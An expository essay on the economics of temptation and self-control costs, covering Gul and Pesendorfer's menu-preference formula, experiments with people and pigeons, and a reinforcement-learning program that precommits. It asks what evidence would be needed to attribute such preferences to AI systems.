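# Attributing menu preferences and self-control costs to AI systems

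## Menus, temptation and the cost of self-control

In economics and decision theory, a menu is a set of options from which somebody will choose later, and a menu preference is a ranking of menus rather than of single options. The ranking of menus usually follows from the ranking of options. For example, a person who likes fish best will pick the restaurant that serves it. The exceptions are cases where a person would rather not have some option available at all. Economists attribute these cases to temptation, and some add that resisting temptation itself leaves a person worse off, a loss they call the cost of self-control. Economists developed this theory for people, but researchers now also offer choices to AI systems and write about the systems' preferences, so whether the theory could apply to software has become a practical question.

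Some people pay to restrict their own phone use. Brick, a small plastic square that usually costs $59 (Fortune, 2026), blocks certain apps when its owner taps a phone against it, and the owner has to tap it again to get them back (The New York Times, *‘Brick’ it or chain it to the wall?*). Anyone can leave an app unopened for free, yet Brick buyers pay to have it blocked. *Digital addiction* (2026) found the same willingness to pay in an experiment where people set screen-time limits with an app, and it estimates that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for about a third of social media use. Economists call this kind of purchase commitment, which means choosing a restricted menu now so that one cannot take the missing option later.

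An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by taking actions with software, also chooses from a menu of possible actions at each step. A researcher could let the agent give up one of those actions in advance, and the agent might do so even if it then did worse on its task. Whether it would be doing the same thing as the buyer of the Brick depends on what exactly the buyer is doing, and economists have a precise account of that.

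### Choosing a menu, then choosing from it

In this account, the buyer first picks a menu, then picks one option from it and consumes it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, used this setting to study people with a preference for flexibility, who want more options, the opposite of commitment. For such a person, a set of options is at least as good as any of its subsets, and two sets together may be strictly better than either one. Kreps proved that this person chooses as if uncertain about her own future tastes.

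In an example from the economist Mark Dean's lecture notes, *Preference for Commitment* (2017), someone must choose today between a menu with cocoa, a menu with lemonade and a menu with both, for a drink she will have in six months. That day is equally likely to be windy or sunny. Cocoa is worth 3 to her if it is windy and 1 if it is sunny, while lemonade is worth 1 and 2 respectively. Cocoa alone averages 2 and lemonade alone 1.5. With both on the menu, she can wait to see the weather and choose cocoa if it is windy and lemonade if it is sunny, which averages 2.5. She would therefore give up as much as half a unit of value to keep lemonade available, although cocoa is the better drink on average.

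Now take the uncertainty away and leave one fixed utility function, u, which is a number for how good each option is. At stage two this agent will take the best option, so at stage one a menu is worth exactly as much as the best thing on it:

U(A) = the maximum of u(x) over all x in A

Economists' standard agent values a menu by its best option. If a new option beats everything already on the menu, the agent chooses it and the menu's value goes up. Otherwise, the agent ignores it and the value stays the same. Since adding an option never lowers the menu's value, removing one never raises it, so a standard agent would not pay for a Brick, which only restricts its options.

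The argument applies whatever u measures and whether or not the agent is human, so it also applies to a program that gives every action a fixed score and takes the highest-scoring one. Plain score maximisation therefore gives no reason to expect commitment from an AI system, and a system that did give something up to remove an inferior option would need some other description.

### Set betweenness and the formula with two utilities

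One way to explain commitment is to let the utility function change. In a model that the economist Robert Strotz published in 1955, a person plans by one ranking but knows she will later choose by another, so she restricts her future choices. In Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), the chooser has the same preferences throughout, but they are preferences over menus, and a tempting option can make a menu worse just by being on it.

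In their example, a woman prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger in the morning but knows she will crave the hamburger by lunchtime. She ranks three menus: {dish}, with only the vegetarian dish; {burger}, with only the hamburger; and {dish, burger}, with both. She ranks {dish} above {burger}. If she also ranks {dish} above {dish, burger}, the hamburger tempts her. Her ranking of {dish, burger} against {burger} then shows whether she expects to resist. If she expects to give in, she values these two menus equally, because she would eat the hamburger either way. If she expects to resist, she ranks {dish, burger} strictly between {dish} and {burger}, and this ranking is the sign of self-control.

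The axiom that Gul and Pesendorfer call set betweenness turns this pattern into a general rule. If a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then the combined menu, with everything from both, lies somewhere between them (ties with either end are allowed):

A ≿ A ∪ B ≿ B

The symbol ≿ means "is at least as good as", and A ∪ B is the combined menu. The rule reflects the ideas that an option the person doesn't choose can hurt her but never help her, and that only the most tempting of these options matters. The standard agent also satisfies the rule, but trivially, because she is always indifferent between the combined menu and the better of the two menus.

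Gul and Pesendorfer add three more ordinary conditions. The ranking of menus must be complete and transitive, it must be continuous, and it must obey a version of the independence axiom from expected utility theory, under which mixing two menus with the same third menu leaves their order unchanged. (This last condition also assumes that the person does not care whether chance settles a lottery before or after she chooses.) They prove that a ranking satisfies all four conditions exactly when two utility functions, u and v, reproduce it through this formula:

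U(A) = the maximum over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − the maximum over y in A of v(y)

Here u is the commitment utility, which measures how good an option is when it is the only one available, and v is the temptation utility, which measures how tempting it is at the moment of choice. At stage two the person chooses the option that maximises u + v, a compromise between what she wanted earlier and what tempts her now.

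Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, rearrange the formula to make it easier to read. The value of a menu A is the highest available u(x) − c(x, A), where the self-control cost c(x, A) is the temptation utility of the most tempting option on the menu minus that of the option x. This cost is zero when the person chooses the most tempting option, and it grows with the gap in temptation between that option and her choice.

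### Salad, fish and a burger

*Preference for Commitment* (Dean 2022), a later version of the lectures, assigns utilities to a dieter's lunch options. Salad has a commitment utility of 4 and a temptation utility of 0. Fish has 2 and 1, and a burger has 1 and 4. The formula gives these values, shown next to those of a standard agent with the same commitment utility u and no temptation utility v.

| Menu | Choice of the dieter | Self-control cost | Value to the dieter | Value to the standard agent |
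|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Salad, fish | Salad | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fish | Fish | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Salad, burger | Burger | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Burger | Burger | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On a menu of salad and fish, the sum u + v is 4 for salad and 3 for fish, so the dieter eats salad, as she would have done without the fish. But the fish has a temptation utility of 1 and the salad has 0, so resisting the fish has a self-control cost of 1, and the menu is worth 4 − 1 = 3. The fish is a resistible temptation. She would not order it, but she would give up as much as one unit of utility to have it taken off the menu.

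With salad and a burger the sums are 4 and 5, so she eats the burger. Nothing on the menu is more tempting than what she eats, so her self-control cost is zero and the menu is worth 1, the same as a menu with only a burger on it. The burger is an overwhelming temptation because resisting it would have cost her 4 and left her with 4 − 4 = 0, which is worse than giving in. She would pay up to three units to keep it off the menu, and the whole benefit would be a better lunch. A high price for commitment therefore doesn't imply a high self-control cost. In this example the dieter would pay three times as much to avoid the temptation she gives in to as to avoid the one she resists.

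Lotteries make it possible to measure how strongly the burger tempts the dieter without asking her, even though she eats it whenever the menu offers it outright. Suppose a lottery that yields fish nine times in ten and a burger otherwise replaces the fish on the first menu. Its commitment utility is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, and its temptation utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. The dieter still takes the salad, because 4 beats 1.9 + 1.3 = 3.2, and the menu is now worth 4 − 1.3 = 2.7 instead of 3. Moving a tenth of the probability from fish to burger lowered the menu's value by 0.3, so the burger's temptation utility must be 3 units higher than the fish's, which agrees with the 4 and the 1 at the start. Gul and Pesendorfer define v by this same procedure in their proof.

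The strength of temptation can be measured in units of u if a person sometimes resists (leaving aside some degenerate cases, such as a constant u), but not if they always give in. If v becomes very large compared with u, self-control becomes too costly ever to use, and in the limit the person always takes the most tempting option, with u only breaking ties. Gul and Pesendorfer reserve the phrase "overwhelming temptation" for this limiting case, in which behaviour is the same as in Strotz's model of changing tastes. They also show that u and v then no longer share a unit, because v can be stretched by any amount without changing any ranking of menus.

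The formula is also narrower than the everyday idea of temptation. Dekel and colleagues describe a dieter who wants to eat broccoli and who finds one fattening snack on the menu bad and two snacks worse. This seems natural, but it violates set betweenness, because the menu with broccoli, cake and crisps combines two menus that are each better than it. They explain the ranking by the dieter's uncertainty about what she will crave. Some days she will crave salt and other days sugar, so she gives in half the time if the menu has one snack and every time if it has both. With their numbers, broccoli alone is worth 3, broccoli with one snack 1.5, and broccoli with both snacks 0. A system that violated set betweenness might therefore still be subject to temptation of a kind the formula doesn't cover.

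The formula also implies, less plausibly, that in Dean's example a person who can resist fish for the sake of salad, and a burger for the sake of fish, can also resist a burger for the sake of salad. This follows from adding up the utilities, but a person could well resist in the first two cases and still give in to the burger when the alternative is salad.

### Preferring a menu and paying to resist

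The claim that an AI system prefers a restricted menu to the full one and the claim that it incurs a self-control cost need separate evidence. The first claim is weaker, and to support it the system has to choose the restricted menu at stage one, preferably giving something up to get it. The system's choice at stage two can't establish this preference. As Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) point out in *Temptation*, someone who struggles with calories and someone who simply enjoys rich food may order the same meals, and only their choice of menu tells them apart.

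Gul and Pesendorfer prove that, under their formula, a person has self-control at a menu exactly when she would strictly prefer some smaller menu from which she would choose the same thing. In the lunch example, the dieter meets this condition when she eats salad whether or not fish is on the menu, but still prefers the menu without fish. If she prefers the smaller menu but would choose differently from each, as with the burger, she values commitment but has no cost of resisting temptation.

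A person who never resists temptation can also rank the menu of salad and fish strictly between salad alone and fish alone. Dean describes a person with no self-control whose temptations come and go. Suppose that on half of all days fish does not tempt her and she eats salad, worth 4, and that on the other half it does and she eats fish, worth 2. On average the menu of both is worth 3 to her, the same as to the dieter who always resists at a cost of 1. Because this random indulgence produces the same ranking of the three menus as costly self-control, experimenters need more than menu rankings to tell the two types apart. A further possibility, which Lipman and Pesendorfer class as self-deception, is a person who values having the salad available because she believes she might choose it, but never does.

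All of this assumes that the chooser can predict her own behaviour, and many people cannot. Someone who overlooks her temptations will never pay for commitment, even if she eats the burger every time, so the lack of a menu preference is weak evidence that temptation is absent. Someone who underestimates her temptations can end up worse off. In Dean's example, a person signs a contract to pay two dollars if she eats the burger, expecting the fine to hold her to salad. The temptation is stronger than she expected, so she eats the burger and pays the fine. The same caution is important for AI systems, because a system may choose a menu and act on it in separate runs that have little in common. Its menu choice is informative about temptation only to the extent that it rests on a forecast of the later act.

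An agent may also want a shorter menu for reasons other than temptation. Economists have used rankings of menus to model regret and the effort of thinking a choice over, among other things. Dekel and colleagues concede that other factors may produce the same behaviour and that it is "not possible to prove that the agent was tempted". They offer their axioms as a reasonable way to pick out behaviour that temptation could explain. This aim is more modest than proving temptation, and it is probably the right one to carry over to machines.

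On a literal reading, the statement that a system incurs a self-control cost means that something in the system pulls towards one option and that resisting the pull has a cost for it. On an as-if reading, the statement is only a compact way to describe and predict what the system does. Even for human choosers, there is a dispute over whether u and v have to stand for mental states.

### Language models and their internal signals

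Most of the AI systems in question are language models, which are neural networks, made of layers of simple connected units, that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers then refine them partly by reinforcement learning, in which they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in response. While a model processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, the model's activations. A feature is a pattern in those activations that researchers have matched to a concept. Much evidence suggests that many features are directions in the space of activations, according to the review *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026). A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to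 predict a quantity from the activations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict how highly a model ranks a task. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes.

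## People who pay to remove a temptation

Someone who buys a Brick might expect to give in without it, or might expect to resist but want to avoid the effort. Her purchase doesn't show which, because nobody sees what she would have done with her phone unlocked. To find out, an experimenter has to let people ask for a restricted menu and then give some of them the full one anyway. *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert 2018) did this with 120 people in a laboratory at New York University. It also recorded what they expected to do, which makes it a good standard for judging the rest of the evidence.

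### A dull task and a secret story

Toussaert needed an option that people would find enticing but think they shouldn't take, so she used their curiosity about each other. Each subject had ten minutes to write down something incredible or strange that had happened to them. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened its envelope in front of everyone and looked surprised.

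The subjects then learned that their paid task was to watch a four-digit number that changed every second. The task would last up to an hour (in practice 45 minutes), and five times, without warning, the computer would prompt them for the last number they had seen. Each correct answer earned $2. Anyone who read the story during the task would earn money on only four of the five prompts, so reading it could cost $2.

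Before the task, subjects ranked three menus. The restricted menu removed the box for the code that opened the story. The story-only menu guaranteed the story and paid subjects for four prompts. The full menu let subjects decide during the task whether and when to read. Half the time the computer assigned the full menu regardless of the subject's ranking, so Toussaert could observe how people who had asked for the restricted menu dealt with the full one. Otherwise it drew one of the three at random, with better odds for menus the subject had ranked higher, which gave subjects a reason to rank honestly.

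Someone who is indifferent between two menus loses nothing by ranking one above the other, so she also asked subjects how much they would give up to get a higher-ranked menu instead of the next one down. Some could offer up to 50 cents, and others up to ten extra minutes of unpaid work on the task.

Forecasts were harder to collect, because paying people for correctly predicting their own behaviour gives them a reason to change the behaviour to fit the prediction. Toussaert instead asked each subject to guess what another participant with the same ranking would choose from the full menu, and paid $2 for a correct guess. She also asked, without payment, how likely they were to read the story themselves. Excluding those who were unsure, about 90 percent of subjects gave consistent answers to the two questions.

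### How people ranked the menus

Three menus allow 13 rankings, counting ties, so each would come up 7.7 percent of the time if people ranked at random. The table gives the main rankings. The last column counts subjects as indifferent between two menus if they would pay nothing to swap one for the other, and as having a preference if they would pay.

| Ranking, best menu first | Usual interpretation | Share by ranking | Share after payments |
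|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, full, story-only | Tempted, expects to resist | 35.8% | 23.3% |
| Restricted, then full and story-only tied | Tempted, expects to give in | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Restricted and full tied, then story-only | Not tempted | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| Full menu first | Wants to keep the choice open | 34.2% | about 17% |
| Restricted, story-only, full | Dislikes having the choice | 6.7% | 8.3% |

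Toussaert calls people with the ranking in the top row self-control types. They make up 23 to 36 percent of the sample, depending on how strictly one counts, which is three to almost five times the share expected by chance. In standard models of dynamic inconsistency, such as Strotz's model of changing tastes, people want commitment only because they expect to give in. These models predict the ranking in the second row, which three of the 120 people gave.

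The theory does not fit everybody, since at least 49 of the 120 people gave rankings that violate set betweenness. Most of them did so because they liked the full menu best, as people with Kreps's preference for flexibility do. Of the 43 people who gave the self-control ranking, 25 would pay something for the restricted menu over the full one, and the average offer across all 43 was only 14 cents. Some experimenters have found even less willingness to pay. Toussaert cites a study in which 59 percent of subjects wanted commitment when it was free and almost nobody did at 25 cents.

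### Why the ranking is not enough

In Dean's example, a dieter who always makes the effort to resist fish and a person who gives in to it on half of all days rank the same three menus identically. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, prove that for every ranking the formula with u and v can produce, there is a person who never exercises self-control, whose temptations vary in strength, and who ranks all menus the same way.

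Their construction is short. Suppose that the person who plans does not know which future self will do the choosing. Each future self simply takes whatever maximises v + a·u, where a is a number drawn at random from between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely. If a is close to 0, the temptation decides almost everything, and if a is close to 1, the future self gives u its full weight. Nobody struggles with anything, and the planner judges the outcome by u alone. The value of a menu is then the average of u over all the choices that the future selves might make. Dekel and Lipman show that

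average over a of u(choice at a) = max(u + v) − max v

and the right-hand side is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. To see why, let M(a) be the highest value of v + a·u on the menu. When a goes up slightly, M goes up by that amount times the u of the current choice. (A switch to another option makes no difference at that point, because the two are tied when the switch happens.) Adding up u over all values of a from 0 to 1 therefore gives M(1) − M(0), the highest u + v minus the highest v.

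In the lunch example, salad scores 4a and fish scores 1 + 2a, so the future self picks salad whenever a is above one half. The planner is then Dean's person who gives in on half of all days, and the menu is worth as much to her as to the dieter who always resists. This equality holds for every menu, including menus of lotteries, so an experimenter cannot tell the two people apart by asking about more menus.

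A planner with random indulgence values a menu at the average value of what she ends up choosing from it, so if she would always resist, she has no reason to pay for commitment. Dekel and Lipman prove a more general result: if two people rank single options alike and make the same choices from menus, but one has self-control costs and the other has only random lapses, the one with the costs wants commitment more. To tell the two apart, an experimenter therefore needs to observe both which menus people choose and how often they then give in.

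### Forecasts, choices and what the payments followed

Toussaert had both, and also the forecasts. Of the 43 people with the self-control ranking, one guessed that a person with the same ranking would read the story. The computer gave 27 of them the full menu, and one of those 27 read the story, compared with 25 percent of the other subjects who had the full menu. Under the stricter classification by payments, one of 16 self-control types read the story, compared with 21 percent of the others. That difference is no longer statistically significant, mostly because so few people are left.

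Random indulgence could explain these rankings only if the chance of giving in were very close to zero, and then commitment would be worth very little. Reading the story cost at most $2, so at a rate of one in 27 the expected loss is about 7 cents, half of the average offer. This calculation leaves out regret, and the sums are so small that it is weak evidence by itself.

The payments allow a better test because the two explanations tie them to different things. If λ is a person's chance of reading the story when offered the choice, then a person who fears random lapses should pay

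λ × [u(not reading) − u(reading)]

for the restricted menu, while a person who expects to resist at a cost should pay

v(reading) − v(not reading)

In the first formula the payment rises with the chance of giving in, and in the second it rises with how tempting the story is. Among the 43, people who admitted to some interest in the story offered 20 cents on average, and those who did not offered 7. People who were less than certain they would resist offered 13 cents, and people who were certain offered 15. Once Toussaert controlled for interest, those most confident of resisting offered slightly more, if anything, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people paid because they feared giving in.

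This is the most persuasive part of the experiment, though it depends on 43 people and amounts of a few cents each. As a check, she used subjects' stated chances of reading to estimate how much money each should have expected to lose by giving in. Across subjects, these estimates had almost no relationship to the payments, which favours a self-control cost. But the two were about equal on average, as random indulgence would predict, and she warns that the confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a strong relationship.

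### Did the story distract people who resisted it?

If resisting the story takes effort, people should do worse at the task when the story is available. Toussaert found that 32.2 percent of people with the full menu answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 51.7 percent of those with the restricted menu. The full-menu group averaged 3.8 correct answers, and the restricted-menu group averaged 4.2.

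This evidence is suggestive at best. The computer's assignment of menus was random only after accounting for how each person ranked them, and people who wanted the restricted menu were already better at the task. With controls for this, the gap in perfect scores is still about 19 percentage points but only marginally significant (p < 0.1), and Toussaert says the study was too small to detect modest differences. The full-menu group also includes the 16 people who read the story and so had something else to look at. On three of her four measures of conflict between reading and people's own plans, Toussaert found that the gap was concentrated among people who had such a conflict. This pattern appeared for perfect scores but not for the number of correct answers.

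The whole experiment took place within two hours, in a quiet room where the story was the only distraction. Toussaert suspects that this helped people predict their own behavior so well. Field experiments would show how widely the result holds, but when economists at Oxford registered one in 2025, they described the existing evidence on self-control costs as limited to the laboratory (AEA RCT Registry, *Multidimensional Temptation*, 2025).

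### Bidding to have the food taken away

Raio and Glimcher (2021) used larger sums in *Quantifying the subjective cost of self-control in humans*. They recruited people on a diet, asked them to come hungry, and had them rate 20 foods to find one that each person found very tempting and bad for the diet. Each person got $10 and could bid any part of it to have that food replaced by a less tempting one for half an hour. They bid once before the food was brought into the room, then every two or three minutes for 30 minutes after it arrived.

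Each bid had a 2 percent chance of counting. If it counted, the participant drew a random price between $0 and $10. If her bid was at least as high as the price, she paid the price and the tempting food was removed. Otherwise, she kept her money and the food stayed. Under these rules, a participant did best by bidding the most she was willing to pay. Because so few bids counted, most participants spent a final half hour alone with the food, and the experimenters checked afterwards whether they had eaten it.

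| Condition | Dieters | Average bid | Ate the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 32 | $1.57 | 22% |
| Food, and a $15 loss for eating it | 34 | $2.85 | 0% |
| Food, after three minutes with a forearm in ice water | 31 | $3.38 | 23% |
| Ice water and the $15 loss | 31 | $2.74 | 0% |

The bids did not rise as people sat with the food, and the first bid, made before the food arrived, was about as high as the rest, so these dieters apparently knew in advance how much they would pay to have it removed. In a fifth study, 16 new dieters saw pictures of foods and bid to avoid them for periods of one minute to an hour. They offered an average of $1.16 to avoid the least tempting food, $2.99 for the middle one and $4.96 for the most tempting, and they offered more for longer periods. Both patterns are what we should see if bids measure the cost of self-control.

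Raio and Glimcher call the most a person will pay to remove a temptation her subjective cost of self-control, but they concede that their task cannot separate the discomfort of resisting from the fear of giving in. The bids people made when eating carried a $15 loss suggest that fear played a part. For a dieter who would resist anyway, Gul and Pesendorfer's formula sets the price of commitment at the gap in temptation utility, which a fine for eating doesn't widen. The fine can raise the bids of people who would otherwise have eaten, but they were only about a fifth of the group in the first study. Yet the average bid rose by more than 80 percent, as one would expect if many people were buying insurance against a lapse that had become more expensive.

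The ice water results point the other way. Ice water doubled the bids but didn't change the share who ate, which fits a higher self-control cost better than a higher risk of failing. This isn't certain, because the dieters gave no forecasts and may have expected to fail more often than they did. (In the group that faced both ice water and the fine, the ice water didn't raise stress hormones, so that group provides little evidence about stress.) The experimenters also told participants what they were measuring, and they acknowledge that some may have bid to please them.

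### Information that people would rather not be offered

Roy-Chowdhury (2023), in *Temptation to Consume Information*, moved Toussaert's design online and replaced the story with possible bad news. Participants in the United States could take a $4 bonus or turn it down. For 15 percent of them, taking it cut a donation to charity by $15, but nobody knew whether they were in that group. Ninety-one percent took the money. A day or two later, they could pay between 25 cents and $1 to open a virtual envelope and find out whether they had reduced the donation. By then it was too late to change anything, so the answer could only affect how they felt.

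In the first session, 662 people ranked three menus: no envelope, an envelope that would open automatically, and a choice. To confirm each strict preference, they had to do a small chore, dragging sliders to set positions. Forty-nine percent ranked no envelope above both other menus, including 38 percent with Toussaert's self-control ranking and 11 percent who were indifferent between the other two. The 49 percent falls to 21 if it includes only people who would also give up money for their preference.

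Half of the participants got the choice regardless of their ranking. Among those who had wanted no envelope but got the choice anyway, 4 of 134 paid to open it. Here again people asked for protection from something they nearly always turned down. But about half of those who explained their wish for commitment in written comments seemed to worry about giving in. Others seemed more concerned with avoiding the self-control cost, such as the one who wrote "I'd rather not know and not have to make the decision."

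Roy-Chowdhury's new idea was to measure the self-control cost by how long people spent on the page with the offer. People with the self-control ranking took 13 seconds on average, and those who had seen no difference between the choice and the automatic envelope took 18. Across both groups, people who had offered more money for commitment a day earlier tended to take longer. Roy-Chowdhury interprets this as a sign that people had correctly foreseen how hard it would be to refuse.

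Time spent on the page is a doubtful measure of self-control, however. The people who took longest, up to 26 seconds, were among those who had wanted the choice and whose own rankings showed no temptation. They were probably undecided. Of the larger groups, the self-control types were the quickest. Hesitation may include the effort of resisting, but it also includes ordinary uncertainty about what one wants, and the time taken doesn't distinguish between them.

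### The observations behind the ascription

Experimenters could take it for granted that the person who ranked the menus would be the one facing the choice. They had to observe the rest, and only Toussaert collected all of it:

- People chose the restricted menu over the full one and gave something up for it, whether money, time or a chore. This separates a preference from a tie that they broke at random.
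- They also ranked the full menu above having the tempting option imposed on them, so they did not expect to give in for certain.
- Before the choice, they forecast that they would resist. Someone who fears random lapses would forecast at least some chance of giving in.
- Some of them faced the full menu against their wishes, and nearly all resisted. This confirms the forecast, and it takes an experimenter who sometimes overrides the request.
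- The price they would pay rose with how tempting the option was, and did not rise with their own estimate of the chance of giving in. In the food experiments only the first half of this is known.
- Something got worse for them while they resisted. The evidence for this is the weakest, consisting of the drop in perfect scores and the longer hesitation over the envelope, and either could have another cause.

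## Pigeons and simple programs that limit their own choices

Toussaert got much of her evidence by asking people what they expected to do. Pigeons and simple programs can't answer such questions, but researchers have attributed commitment to both based only on their choices. A program is an especially clear case because its programmers can list every quantity it computes.

### Two seconds of grain or four

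In 1972 the psychologists Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green reported an experiment in which pigeons chose between two seconds' access to grain, available at once, and four seconds' access after a four-second wait. The pigeons always took the smaller, immediate reward.

Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. After either peck, T seconds passed. One key then gave the bird the full menu, which was the original choice between the two rewards, and the other gave it a restricted menu with only the larger, delayed reward. When T was short, the pigeons chose the full menu and then took the small reward. When T was long, they chose the restricted menu and got twice as much grain. Because the T seconds were over before the final choice, their length changed only how far away both rewards were when the bird chose its menu.

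The usual explanation is how animals discount delayed rewards. Under exponential discounting, each second of delay takes away the same percentage of a reward's value, so adding T seconds to both delays would shrink both values by the same factor and never change which reward the animal prefers. Human and animal choices fit hyperbolic discounting better, where a reward of size A after a delay of d is worth A / (1 + kd) and k sets how fast the value falls.

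Suppose that k is 1 and that a second of grain is worth one unit. At the final choice, the small reward is worth 2 and the large one 4/5 = 0.8, so the bird takes the small one. Seen from T seconds earlier, they are worth 2 / (1 + T) and 4 / (5 + T). These are equal when T is 3, and for any longer T the large reward is worth more. The full menu is worth only as much as the small reward, since that is what the bird will take from it, so the bird does better by its own current valuation if it picks the restricted menu. (The switch at three seconds depends on the assumed k.)

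Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, tested for the reversal directly, without any option to commit. Six pigeons, kept hungry at 80 percent of their normal weight, chose between a shorter access to grain and a longer one that always came four seconds later. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whichever they chose, so taking the sooner reward didn't bring the next trial forward. As the delay before the shorter access rose from 0 to 12 seconds, all six birds switched to the longer one.

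### Pecking a key to remove a later one

George Ainslie's experiment, published in 1974, is closer to buying a Brick, because the birds had to do something to remove the tempting option. Ten pigeons could peck a key for a small, immediate food reward or leave it alone and get a larger one later. Most of them pecked it on more than 95 percent of trials. Ainslie then added a key of another colour earlier in the trial, and pecking this one prevented the tempting key from becoming available. Three birds consistently pecked the early key, which forced them to wait for the larger reward. They did not peck it when doing so left the tempting key available, so they weren't pecking it just because they liked pecking coloured keys.

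Ainslie, in *Annotated Bibliography*, calls the learning robust in the birds that managed it, and concludes that they "were motivated to forestall their own future behavior". The other seven did not learn to commit. If nearly every pigeon's preference reverses with delay, as the 1981 results suggest, a reversal can't be enough to produce commitment. The bird probably also has to discover the link between an early peck and food that arrives much later. Ainslie reports that rats can also learn to use devices whose only effect is to block their own later change of preference.

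The birds committed in both experiments, but neither experiment shows them resisting temptation. Whenever the small reward was on offer, they took it every time in Rachlin and Green's experiment and almost every time in Ainslie's. That makes it an overwhelming temptation, and giving in to one carries no self-control cost in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. A predictable reversal of preference is enough to explain the results. A pigeon may feel some strain on the rare trial when it leaves the tempting key alone, but these data don't measure it.

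Green and Rachlin later tested a weaker form of commitment in *Commitment using punishment*. Both branches now led to a choice between the small and the large reward, but on one branch a blackout followed the small reward as punishment. The pigeons chose that branch more often as the delay before the final choice grew. This resembles the dieter's contract in Dean's example. The birds could still take the small reward and accept the blackout, and occasionally did. But the blackout may have made the small reward less attractive, so waiting for the large one on this branch is not evidence of costly resistance either.

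Experiments with people can separate the two more cleanly. *Restricting Temptations* had one task in which men could give up the ability to take a small immediate reward, and another in which they had to resist that reward the whole time they waited for a larger one.

### A program that commits

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010), in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, wrote a program that faces the same kind of two-stage choice as the pigeons. It uses temporal difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. For each situation, or state, that it can be in, the program stores an estimate of the reward still to come, discounted for delay. When it moves from state x to state y after d steps, it corrects the estimate for x by a tenth of the error:

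new V(x) = V(x) + 0.1 × [γ^d × (R + V(y)) − V(x)]

Here R is the reward on leaving x, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of value that remains after each step of delay.

A single learner of this kind discounts exponentially, so its preferences never reverse. Kurth-Nelson and Redish therefore ran 1,000 learners in parallel, with values of γ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The program averages their estimates and picks each available state with a probability proportional to its average estimate. The average of many exponential curves comes close to a hyperbola.

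Two learners are enough to show how averaging can reverse a preference. Suppose a reward loses half its value with each step of delay for one learner (γ = 0.5) and a tenth for the other (γ = 0.9). The choice is between 10 units now and 20 units four steps later.

| | Small reward | Large reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the choice, γ = 0.5 | 10 | 1.25 |
| At the choice, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 13.1 |
| **Average at the choice** | 10 | 7.2 |
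| Ten steps earlier, γ = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Ten steps earlier, γ = 0.9 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| **Average ten steps earlier** | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The first learner always values the small reward more, and the second always values the large one more. But ten steps of delay reduce the first learner's estimates almost to zero, so the average is then higher for the large reward.

In the main simulation, the small reward was 10 units after one step, the large one was 50 units after 50 steps, and the program chose its menu 100 steps before it could choose a reward. After training, it picked the small reward over the large one by 5.2 to 1, and the restricted menu over the full one by 2.3 to 1.

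The hyperbolic formula with k = 1, which the program approximates, explains these ratios. At the final choice the small reward is worth 10/2 = 5 and the large one 50/51 = 0.98, so the program takes the small one about 84 percent of the time. From 100 steps earlier, the restricted menu is worth 50/151 = 0.33. The full menu is worth about 0.14, the weighted average of 10/102 = 0.098 in the 84 percent of cases where the program will take the small reward and 0.33 in the rest.

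### When it commits, and when it doesn't

The program commits only if the small reward is big enough for the program to prefer it when it is close, but not so big that the program also prefers it from a distance. With the other settings unchanged, the formula gives a range of about 2 to 34 units. The delay between the two choices also has to be long enough, about ten steps for a small reward of 10 units. With no delay, the program favours the full menu as strongly as it favours the small reward. Its preference for the restricted menu rises with the delay, as it did in Rachlin and Green's pigeons.

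Steeper discounting can make a program more or less likely to commit, depending on when it makes the menu choice. If the menu choice comes shortly before the final one, a program that discounts more steeply is less likely to commit, because the small reward is more tempting. If it comes long before, the same program is more likely to commit, because the two delays look almost the same from that distance and the program chooses by the size of the reward.

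In another run with steeper discounting, a program with 1,000 learners committed and one with 100 did not, although their average discount curves were almost the same. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish raised the γ of the most patient of the 100 learners from 0.99 to 0.999, that program committed too. Whether a system commits can therefore depend on a small detail of how it values the distant future, so an observer who saw it start to commit would be wrong to infer that it had gained a new faculty of self-restraint.

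Kurth-Nelson and Redish also tested three earlier models of hyperbolic discounting, and none of them committed. Each stores a single value per state. After the delay between the two choices, the full menu has a value somewhere between those of the small and large rewards, while the restricted menu has the value of the large one. If the small reward is worth more than the large one at that point, the full menu is worth more than the restricted one. Discounting both values over the same delay keeps them in the same order, so the model also picks the full menu at the start. This argument doesn't apply to the program with 1,000 learners, because two menus with similar average values can lose value at different speeds. Most of the full menu's value comes from the impatient learners, so it fades faster.

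### No cost in the code

The program computes estimates from rewards, delays and discount factors, averages them, and picks a state at random with the averages as weights. It subtracts nothing when it passes up the small reward. Having the small reward available makes the full menu worse only because the program usually takes it. Kurth-Nelson and Redish make the same distinction between self-control, which takes an act of willpower to avoid an impulsive choice, and precommitment, their word for commitment, which takes the choice away.

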